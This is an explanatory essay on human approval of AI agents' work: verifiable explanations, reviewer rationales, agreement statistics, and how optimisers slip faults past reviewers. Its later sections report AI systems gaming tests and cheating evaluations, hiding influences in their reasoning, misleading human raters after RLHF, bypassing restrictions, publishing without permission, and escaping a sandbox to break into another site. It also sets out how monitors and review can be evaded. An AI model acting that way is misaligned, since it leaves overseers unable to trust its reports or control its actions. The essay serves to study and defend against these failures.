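*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. On this account, explanations often fail because most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

The best evidence that explanations help reviewers comes from a task where the explanations are easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers in hard mazes, because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, but made no difference in easy ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow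 or a correct answer earned more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

Suppose a reviewer thinks that one change in twenty contains a certain fault, and would spend 100 minutes to avoid approving a change that has it. Checking a change for the fault is then worth up to five minutes. If a rationale cuts the check from eight minutes to three, the reviewer will make the check, but if it cuts it only to six, the reviewer will still skip it.

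The other experiments mostly fit this account. A highlighted phrase in a beer review is hard to judge without reading the rest of the review, so it saves little effort. A table of facts about a student isn't enough to confirm that the student passed. In the Harvard experiment, rationales didn't change how often evaluators followed the AI on objective criteria, but on subjective ones they followed it 12 percentage points more often when given a rationale. On objective criteria, evaluators who clicked around more in the AI's advice to reject also overrode it more often, especially when it came with a rationale. Checking the advice may have led them to override it, but they may also have clicked more because they already doubted it.

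One weakness of the theory is that it is easy to explain away a null result by saying the task must have been hard to verify. A fairer test would have people rate in advance how long each explanation takes to check. None of these experiments used code, where checking an explanation can take anywhere from seconds to hours. A reviewer can confirm "Nothing calls this function" with a quick search, but might need an afternoon to check "This is safe because traffic is low at night."

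It makes sense to ask an agent for claims that a reviewer can check quickly, each with the search, test or log that would confirm it. The reviewer still has to judge whether that evidence supports the claim, because an agent can supply a passing test that doesn't cover the risky case.

A team can also ask for the best argument against the change. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested a similar idea, evaluative AI, on people reporting illegal online content. Evaluative AI generally presents evidence for and against the possible answers instead of defending one. When the AI was right, people took longer to decide with this approach than with conventional explanations. Their accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 86.7%, a difference that could be chance. When the AI was wrong, they lost less accuracy than with conventional explanations. This benefit depended on the type of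 error, though, and when the AI's advice was too broad, people were just as likely to remove too much with either approach.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A claim the reviewer can check is useful whatever led the model to make it. But sometimes the reviewer wants to know why an agent made an edit, for example to judge whether it will make similar ones elsewhere. For that, the stated reasoning must be *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what caused the output.

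In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and picked out the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole almost every time, but in most of the tasks their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

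METR, which evaluates AI models, published more encouraging results later that year. When a hint was so complicated that the model had to work through it in writing, the reasoning nearly always revealed that the model had used it. Long written reasoning may therefore be fairly informative about hard problems. A change rationale is usually a short summary that the agent writes after finishing the edit, so it is probably closer to the cases where models didn't mention the hints. The models in Chen's study are several generations old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current agents.

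### Withholding the agent's explanations

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode doesn't see the agent's explanations. Otherwise the agent could persuade it to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed to a deletion. Anthropic also hides the output of the agent's tools from the classifier, which keeps out instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page.

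When Anthropic also included the agent's messages and the tool output, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Given only the actions, without the user's messages, the classifier let the fewest such actions through but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. This is weak evidence about explanations in particular, because Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool output together, doesn't report how much worse the classifier became, and used a test set of only 52 actions.

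If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell without this information whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. A human reviewer would want to know, and can find out from the log without reading the agent's argument.

A sensible compromise for human reviewers is to control the order in which they see the material. The reviewer first reads the goal, in the words of whoever set the task, and then the edit and the evidence. The tool shows the agent's rationale only after the reviewer has recorded a provisional verdict, and logs whether the verdict changes. If reviewers often reject a planted fault but approve it after reading the rationale, the team should stop showing rationales.

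### What a reviewer gains from writing a reason

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) ran a randomised test of compulsory written reasons with students in a data science course. Each student drafted a short proposal and received eight AI suggestions, four of them deliberately flawed, including one that cited an invented theory. All 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and half also had to write a reason for each decision.

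| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The students who wrote reasons did not simply become more suspicious. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), another experiment on AI advice, gives the usual formulas for separating sensitivity from the criterion. If *H* is the share of flawed suggestions that people reject, *F* the share of sound ones they reject, and *Z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

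sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*), and criterion = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

Calculated from the averages in the table, sensitivity rises from about 0.5 to 1.3, while the criterion falls only from about 0.6 to 0.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better ability to tell the suggestions apart.

A third group of students could accept all eight suggestions with one click, and 32% did, compared with 31% of the students who had to decide on each suggestion but gave no reasons. The extra clicks evidently made no difference. The experiment can't show whether the reasoning itself helped or just the extra time. Half of the suggestions were also flawed, far more than in most review queues, and the students had little at stake.

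#### Accountability and thinking first

A written reason with a name on it also makes the reviewer accountable. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied people doing simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants who had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance followed fewer of the aid's wrong instructions and missed fewer events that it failed to report.

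A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability promotes careful thinking mainly when people know beforehand that they will have to explain how they decided to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know. A team can approximate this by telling reviewers that an experienced engineer will read a random sample of their reasons. A reviewer who knows that the manager wants changes to go out quickly has an incentive to approve them quickly.

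Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested ways to make people think before they rely on an AI. In a task about choosing healthier ingredients, some of the 199 participants had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. People accepted wrong advice less often with all three methods than with ordinary explanations. As Vasconcelos and colleagues note, they also accepted correct advice less often, and they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A team that uses one of these methods should therefore expect complaints and shouldn't judge whether it works by satisfaction surveys.

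#### The cost in time

Among students who did not accept everything, those who had to write reasons took a median of 297 seconds for the eight decisions, compared with 121 for those who didn't have to, or about 22 extra seconds per decision. A useful reason for a code change will take longer. If it takes two minutes, writing one for each of the example team's 80 daily reviews raises utilisation from 80% to 91% and the average wait from 8 minutes to about 28.

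Requiring reasons only for the 60 escalated changes takes two hours a day and costs $200. If that raises the catch rate from 60% to 65%, the team stops one more harmful change every three days, at a cost of about $570 each. The five-point gain is an assumption, which the team can test by requiring reasons for a random half of its planted tests. Detecting a gain that small would take thousands of tests, so checking for a gain as large as the students' is more realistic.

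Many teams require a reason only for a rejection, because the author needs to know what to fix. This makes approval the easier choice. An approval that overrules an automated warning should need at least as much explanation as a rejection.

### How reasons turn into boilerplate

Even in a single class session, many of the students' reasons were empty. When they accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often gave a vague endorsement such as "it's reasonable". Others repeated the benefits described in the suggestion. Some rejected every flawed suggestion with "Not really necessary", which didn't show that they had found anything wrong.

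Some longer reasons were wrong too. Of the students who rejected the invented theory, 24 objected that it contradicted their argument or had nothing to do with it, and 18 of them raised no other objection. Only 14 mentioned that the facts were doubtful. A student who rejects a false claim only because it is inconvenient might accept the next one if it supports the argument.

Reviewers who write reasons every day for months will probably do worse than students who did it once, and they can have an AI write the reasons for them. A team can look for several signs of this:

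- The same wording appears on unrelated changes.
- The reason shares long phrases with the agent's own rationale.
- The reviewer submitted a detailed reason within seconds of opening the change.
- The reason given for rejecting a planted test doesn't mention the planted fault.

A team can also test whether reasons are too vague by showing a colleague each reason with three changes of the same type and asking which one it belongs to. With 30 reasons, guessing would give about 10 correct matches, and 15 or more would happen by luck only about 4% of the time. If colleagues do no better than guessing, the reasons could have been about any of the changes.

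If the written reasons are boilerplate, it is usually better to ask for fewer and read a larger share of them than to set a minimum length, which mostly produces longer boilerplate.

### A scoring guide

The guide below gives one point for each test that a reason passes.

| Test | Change rationale | Decision rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Names the setting or behaviour that changes | Names the fault or risk that decided the matter |
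| Checkable | Makes a claim that a reviewer can confirm in minutes | Says what the reviewer looked at, so others can repeat the check |
| Tied to evidence | Links the main claim to a relevant test, log or search | Points to a line of code, a log or a test result |
| Names the rejected alternative | Gives another way to reach the goal, and why the agent did not use it | Gives another possible decision, and why the reviewer did not choose it |
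| Says what would show it wrong | Gives a result that would make the change a mistake | Gives a fact that would reverse the decision |

Here it is applied to the retry change from the packet, which raises the limit for both checkout and refunds.

| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Change rationale | "Improves payment reliability by adding retries, in line with best practice. All tests pass." | "Raises maximum retries from 0 to 3. In a replay of 10,000 checkouts (log linked), failures fell from 1.8% to 0.6%. A separate setting for checkout would also work but needs an edit to the checkout service. Refunds use this setting and have no test. The change is unsafe if a repeated request can refund a customer twice." |
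| Decision rationale | "Too risky, please rework." | "Rejected. The refund service's request code (linked) sends no number to prevent duplicates, so a late reply could cause a second refund. Releasing it and watching for trouble would not recover the money. Give checkout its own setting. This decision is wrong if the payment provider discards duplicate refunds itself." |

The weak change rationale gets one point because a reviewer can confirm that the tests pass. It gets none for evidence because passing them doesn't show that payments became more reliable. The weak decision rationale gets no points, although the decision is correct. Both strong rationales get all five points.

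The strong change rationale argues for a change the reviewer should reject. It still deserves its five points because the guide scores the reason rather than the change, and this reason leads the reviewer directly to the fault. An agent that has learned to sound specific can earn points with false details, so whoever scores a reason should open at least one of its links.

Nobody has yet shown that reviewers whose reasons score well under this guide catch more harmful changes. A team can check this by scoring the reasons reviewers wrote for its planted tests, without telling the scorer which faults those reviewers found.

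### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Written reasons can also show whether reviewers apply the same standard. To measure this, two reviewers read the same set of changes (say, 200) without seeing each other's decisions.

| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 170 | 10 |
| First reviewer rejects | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 180 of the 200, or 90%. But each approves 90% of changes, so they would agree on 82% even if they decided at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The usual correction is *Cohen's kappa*:

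*κ* = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*),

where *A* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance. Here *κ* is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Put more simply, at least one of them rejected 30 changes, and they both rejected only 10 of those.

The estimate is imprecise. With 200 changes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.7, and the second readings alone take 50 hours. Escalated changes give more information per hour because reviewers reject more of them, but the result then applies only to that queue. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two reviewers, and a weighted version suits scores such as those from the guide.

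Reviewers can agree and both be wrong, so a team should consider the catch rate as well as how often reviewers agree. Comparing their written reasons can also expose errors. If two reviewers reject the same change for different faults, either each missed something or one of them is mistaken.

When reviewers disagree, their reasons usually show what kind of problem the team has. If one knew that refunds share the setting and the other did not, the packet needs a better list of what the change can affect. If both knew and disagreed about how much risk to accept, the team needs a policy, because more information won't settle the disagreement.

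### Turning decisions into rules

If reviewers keep settling the same dispute the same way for the same reason, the team can write that reason down as a rule. The refund decision suggests an automated check that blocks any increase in retries for a setting used by a service without duplicate protection. The agent would then get the objection before it submits the change, and no reviewer would have to repeat it. If six of the 60 daily escalations were disputes of this kind, the rule would save 90 minutes a day and reduce utilisation from 80% to 74%.

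A reviewer's comment like "Too risky, please rework" can't become a rule because it doesn't identify which other changes the objection applies to. Approvals recorded without reasons can mislead too, because they don't show which other actions they cover. According to Anthropic, auto mode's classifier sometimes allowed a dangerous action because the user had approved a similar one earlier. A past decision should decide a new case only if the reason for it still applies.

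Before adopting a rule, the team should run it on past changes and read the cases where it would have reversed a reviewer's decision. The team needs fairly little evidence to adopt a rule that blocks changes, because a mistake causes some rework and the author will complain, but it needs much more for a rule that approves them. If reviewers who catch 60% of harmful changes have read 30 changes of one type and found nothing wrong, as many as 17% of such changes could still be harmful. Changes approved by a rule should stay in the pool for random audits.

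Rules also go out of date. The refund rule is unnecessary once the refund service has duplicate protection, and the strong decision rationale already includes a sentence on what else would reverse it. Keeping that sentence with the rule, along with the name of someone who checks it every few months, makes it much easier to know when to delete the rule.

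## Human approval of systems that optimise for a score

The calculations so far have treated harmful changes as accidents. A programmer who makes a mistake doesn't normally choose the one a reviewer is most likely to miss. An autonomous optimiser can select such mistakes without any intention to deceive, because it tries many changes and keeps the ones that raise its score. If a change counts only after a person approves it, the optimiser is also searching for changes that people approve.

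### The selection effect

Suppose a reviewer misses a harmful change with probability *m*, and the optimiser submits *n* variants of it. If each look is independent, the reviewer stops all of them with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

With a 10% miss rate and ten variants, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

| Miss rate per look | 1 variant | 3 variants | 10 variants | 20 variants |
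|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% | 88% |
| 40% (the worked example) | 40% | 78% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If the agent in the worked example can resubmit each rejected change twice without removing the fault, reviewers stop only 1.5 of the 7 flagged harmful changes a day instead of 4.2. Planted tests would not reveal this, because reviewers see each planted fault only once and the measured catch rate would still be 60%.

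The optimiser also selects changes before the reviewer sees them. Suppose it tries 100 changes that make no real difference, and their measured scores vary by chance. The best one will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than the current version, and the reviewer will see that one, along with a genuine test result. Testing the winner again on fresh data removes this bias, provided the optimiser doesn't then pick another winner.

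#### When the looks are not independent

A reviewer who misses a fault because she doesn't know a rule will probably miss every variant of it, whereas if she knows the rule she will probably catch them all. In the extreme case, she never recognises one kind of fault in ten and always recognises the others. The chance that at least one of ten variants of a single fault passes is then 10%, the same as for one variant. For a given average miss rate, the formula therefore overstates the risk when misses are correlated in this way.

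But an optimiser can also vary the kind of fault. If it tries ten unrelated kinds, the chance that the reviewer misses at least one is back to 65%. Once it finds a kind she misses, later changes with that kind of fault will pass too.

The formula underestimates the chance that a bad change is approved, because the agent can learn from each rejection. If the reviewer's miss rate starts at 10% and rises by two percentage points after each rejection, the chance that at least one of ten bad variants is approved is 88%. The agent may also use the written reason for a rejection to fix only the problem the reviewer noticed. Sending each variant to a different reviewer also helps the agent, because one reviewer may miss a problem that another would catch, and no reviewer has seen the earlier versions.

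### Drift

Drift occurs when each change is acceptable but their combined effect is not. Suppose an online shop lets an optimiser tune its fraud checks to increase completed orders. Reviewers reject any change that would raise fraud losses by more than 1%. Each proposed change would raise them by 0.9%, so reviewers follow their rule correctly and approve it.

| Changes approved | Monthly fraud losses |
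|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 |
| 10 | $109,000 |
| 50 | $157,000 |
| 78 | $201,000 |

If each change were equally likely to raise or lower losses by 0.9%, most of the effects would cancel, and 78 changes would typically move the total by about 8%. The optimiser's changes add up because looser fraud checks raise its score. Reviewers won't solve this by reading each change more carefully, since no single change breaks the rule. A stricter limit only slows the drift. At 0.1% per change, losses still double after about 700 changes, and the system in the worked example proposes more than that in a day.

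Drift can also happen within a single task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this in a model designed to work unattended for long periods. The model sometimes kept looking for ways around a restriction when earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI's controls checked each action separately, so they could miss a harmful sequence of individually acceptable steps. OpenAI paused internal access to the model.

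In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it had restored limited access with a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. If the model appears to be bypassing a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.

OpenAI replayed a small set of situations that had gone wrong before. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It did not report a catch rate or a false alarm rate. The replays are also weak evidence about unfamiliar failures, because OpenAI built the safeguards in response to incidents like these.

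### Training on approvals

An optimiser that isn't trained on reviewers' decisions starts each new task with roughly the same chance of finding one of their blind spots. Training on those decisions alters the optimiser, and whenever a reviewer approves a faulty change, the training rewards whatever produced that change, including whatever caused the fault.

Whether training on human approval leads to more hidden faults depends on how often reviewers approve honest work. In a simple model, each round of training multiplies the odds that the agent uses one approach rather than another by the ratio of their approval rates. If reviewers approve 97% of sound changes and 90% of those with a well-hidden fault, training slowly favours sound work. But if the agent usually can't do a task properly, reviewers might approve 60% of attempts that are open about their shortcomings and 90% of those that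 hide them. Hidden faults that start in 1% of attempts would then be in 37% after ten rounds.

#### An early experiment and its critics

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for human approval makes a model's errors harder to catch. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, trains a language model to produce output that people rate highly, usually with an automated substitute for the human raters. The models in the study answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, or wrote short programs.

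The researchers then asked people to judge output from before and after the training. For the questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
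| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests that mimic human checking | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The students did worse on the trained model's programs even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, it misled people far less often.

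*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the original study's setup. In the question-answering task, the training software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to find the right answer. The automated judge did not see the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument without being able to check it.

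A repeat of the training for the general chatbot ratings used a newer model and gave both the model and the judge the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. That problem also disappeared in a run with the newer model and the cuts restored, although accuracy stayed close to chance. Missing text therefore can't be the whole explanation for the original result.

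Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. They found shortened inputs in the programming task too, but didn't test whether fixing them would change the result. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in normal practice.

Both results fit the simple model. Training rewards good work when the system can do the task and the judge can tell whether it has, and rewards persuasion otherwise. A team that trains an agent on its reviewers' decisions should therefore leave out approvals given without enough information to judge the change, and should prefer later outcomes to approvals when those outcomes are available.

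OpenAI has since examined a related accident in its own training. Automated graders saw the written reasoning of some recent models, so training could have rewarded reasoning that looked good to the graders. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well that reasoning exposes misbehaviour, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure of this kind would do damage. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside AI safety group Redwood Research, mostly agrees with the analysis.

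### Systems that raised their score in unintended ways

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In each round, it picks an earlier version of itself from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That version studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and builds it. The new version then takes a coding test and joins the archive if it still works and can still edit code. The underlying language model stays the same.

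After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. Much of the gain was probably real, because the new features also helped with other models and tests. But Sakana AI, a company involved in the project, reported a separate experiment in which the system was supposed to make fewer false claims about using its tools. One version scored well by defeating the measurement instead of fixing the problem, despite instructions not to. The researchers could trace this because the system keeps a record of every version.

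METR (2026) had difficulty measuring the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for a similar reason. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR considers a model to be cheating when it tries to raise its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

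| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It also notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

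METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was visible, because more worrying tendencies would probably have been noticed too. If later models misbehave much less, METR may become more concerned, since those models could have learned to evade detection. A software team has the same problem when reviewers start finding fewer faults in an agent's work. To tell whether the agent has improved or learned to hide its faults, the team needs evidence that wasn't used to optimise the agent, such as damage found months later.

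### Arguments for and against sign-off

A human reviewer can question the goal itself. In the fraud example, every automated check could show that completed orders had risen. A reviewer could still point out that the shop wants profitable orders and that the optimiser's score leaves out the cost of fraud, which testing against the score cannot reveal.

A person can also stop the whole process. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with better monitoring. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, which would have given people time to act.

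Finally, a human reviewer may catch harmful changes that an automated check misses. If the check misses 10% of harmful changes and the reviewer independently misses 40%, only 4% get past both. But an optimiser that can run the check privately can keep trying until a change passes. Only the reviewer can then stop the harmful changes it submits, and 40% of them get through.

The first argument against sign-off is that human review is too slow. In a separate incident in September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is fast for a human response, but an agent that acts every ten seconds can take about 100 actions in 18 minutes. Overloaded reviewers also approve some changes unread. The approval process then favours changes with faults that reviewers tend to miss.

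Some actions also take effect before anyone can review them. OpenAI's long-running model once published a result on GitHub after being told to share it only internally. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other people had already seen the idea, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited it. This did no harm, but publishing a password could have. Some agents leave no time for review. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one, Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while it works on a task.

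These objections are strongest against approving individual changes. The arguments for human judgement mostly concern the goal, the overall result and the power to stop the system. These involve fewer decisions, so each can get more time. A person who approves the fraud optimiser's goal and checks total losses each month will probably prevent more harm than one who approves 78 changes separately.

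### Measures that make approval count

**Limits on resubmission** reduce the number of chances to get a harmful change through. If a reviewer misses 10% of harmful changes, cutting the number of allowed resubmissions from nine to one lowers the chance that a harmful change eventually passes from 65% to 19%. The limit should apply to the task rather than the text of the change, or an agent could evade it by rewording or splitting its work. Honest authors also need to revise their changes, so the same reviewer should see each new version next to the old ones. After a second rejection, someone should reconsider the task before the agent tries again.

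**Review of cumulative change** compares the current system with a fixed version that people approved earlier. If the shop allows fraud losses to rise by at most 5% from that baseline, and each change adds 0.9%, the optimiser's sixth change breaks the limit. The baseline must stay the same until someone explicitly approves a new one, since updating it after every change would let the drift continue. The total is also easier to measure, because normal monthly variation can hide a 0.9% rise but not a 50% one.

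**Hidden tests** help only while the optimiser can't learn from them, and it can use even a pass or fail result to guide its search. If a hidden test misses 10% of harmful changes and the agent can try ten independent harmful variants, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65%. The team should therefore run these tests late, limit the number of attempts and replace the tests regularly. It should also keep them out of the agent's reach, because some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts targeted hidden test material.

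**Staged release with rollback** limits the damage from a change that reviewers wrongly approved. Suppose a fault would cost $20,000 a day if it reached every customer. If the team releases the change to 1% of customers and undoes it within a day, the loss is about $200, which is below the $357 loss at which reviewing a flagged change pays for itself in the worked example. But the team must watch something other than the optimiser's score, because a bad change to fraud controls would make completed orders look excellent in the first days, while the losses might take weeks to appear. Rollback also can't recover leaked data or money already paid out.

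Tying the pace of changes to review capacity makes the optimiser wait when reviewers fall behind. Unanswered alerts should stop the work too. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Meta's RADAR, by contrast, merges low-risk changes if nobody objects in time. That may be reasonable for dead code, but it would be dangerous for a system that repeatedly tests what its restrictions allow.

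The monitoring behind such alerts adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first automated screen for further review. An AI model does the next stage of review, so people see only what later stages escalate. Activity from OpenAI's most advanced training runs skips the first screen and goes straight to that model.

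#### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI has also begun to tie its training to what it can oversee. In August 2026 it began a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI said it wanted time to harden its research environments and expand monitoring. It also kept its largest planned run on hold.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September, OpenAI proposed guidelines for applying safety cases to training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include manual review of training data, thresholds that block further work, tamper-proof records of what agents do, and automatic pauses. They cover reinforcement learning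 but not the later use of a model.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi reports that the guidelines also provide for written dissents and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

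*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Every research job that runs agents must be linked to an approved safety case, and Control Room denies all output requests if it fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that a model must pass a safety review before it advances to the next stage.

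This gives human approvers time to think, but the selection effect still applies. Suppose three approvers each miss a fatal flaw in a safety case 40% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it 6.4% of the time. If the team can submit five versions that keep the flaw, and each is read afresh and independently, the chance that at least one passes is 28%. Approvers who rely on the same briefing and face the same deadline will tend to miss the same things, so the chance that even the first version passes may be much higher than 6.4%. Keeping earlier versions and dissents attached to the case helps approvers notice when a rejected argument is resubmitted.

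Outside testers can find problems that internal approvers miss. OpenAI resumed its paused training on 1 October with tighter security and no internet access. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal system (Singh, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). Competition may also push a company to approve a case too soon. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it called for industry-wide limits. The first proposed limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

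## Required sign-off in law and in organisations

OpenAI wrote its approval rules for itself. European law also requires human involvement for some automated systems, but the main provisions have little to do with software changes.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems. These include AI used in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for listed purposes in eight sensitive areas. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement among these areas.

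Article 14 of the Act requires that high-risk systems can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Oversight measures should match the system's risks and level of autonomy.

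Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The date for systems embedded in products is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing association.

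Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) sets out the exceptions, which cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under EU guidelines, human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result.

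The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes a 2020 warning from the UK's data regulator that a decision doesn't escape the rules just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. Neither the EU nor the UK test sets a minimum review time or catch rate.

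Article 22 can also give companies a reason to use token review. As Levitina points out, a company might argue that having a reviewer puts a decision outside Article 22, and then not tell people that software was involved. The people affected could then have fewer rights than if the decision had been fully automated, even if the reviewer changed nothing.

### Why most software changes fall outside these rules

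Neither provision covers most automated software changes. A coding agent that edits a shop's checkout page isn't working in one of the eight high-risk areas and makes no decision about a person. Even work on important infrastructure is often exempt. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on draft guidelines, classes AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not AI that optimises a network, predicts its load or manages trouble tickets. None of the examples deals with changes to code.

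An automated change can still affect a system that the law covers. Suppose an agent edits the rule a bank uses to score loan applicants. The scoring system is high-risk and its decisions may fall under Article 22, so the bank must still meet its duties after the change. A large enough change may also require a new assessment of the system. But neither Article 14 nor Article 22 requires anyone to approve the edit, so loan officers could review every application without anyone having read the change that altered all the scores.

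Contracts, security standards and financial-reporting rules may matter more to a software team, and all of them can require approval of changes. This is probably why Meta keeps code covered by US financial-reporting law out of automated review.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stress human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms, which most research suggests they can't do reliably.

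London police officers judged face-recognition matches correct three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges override risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favoured release. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, staff who screen reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

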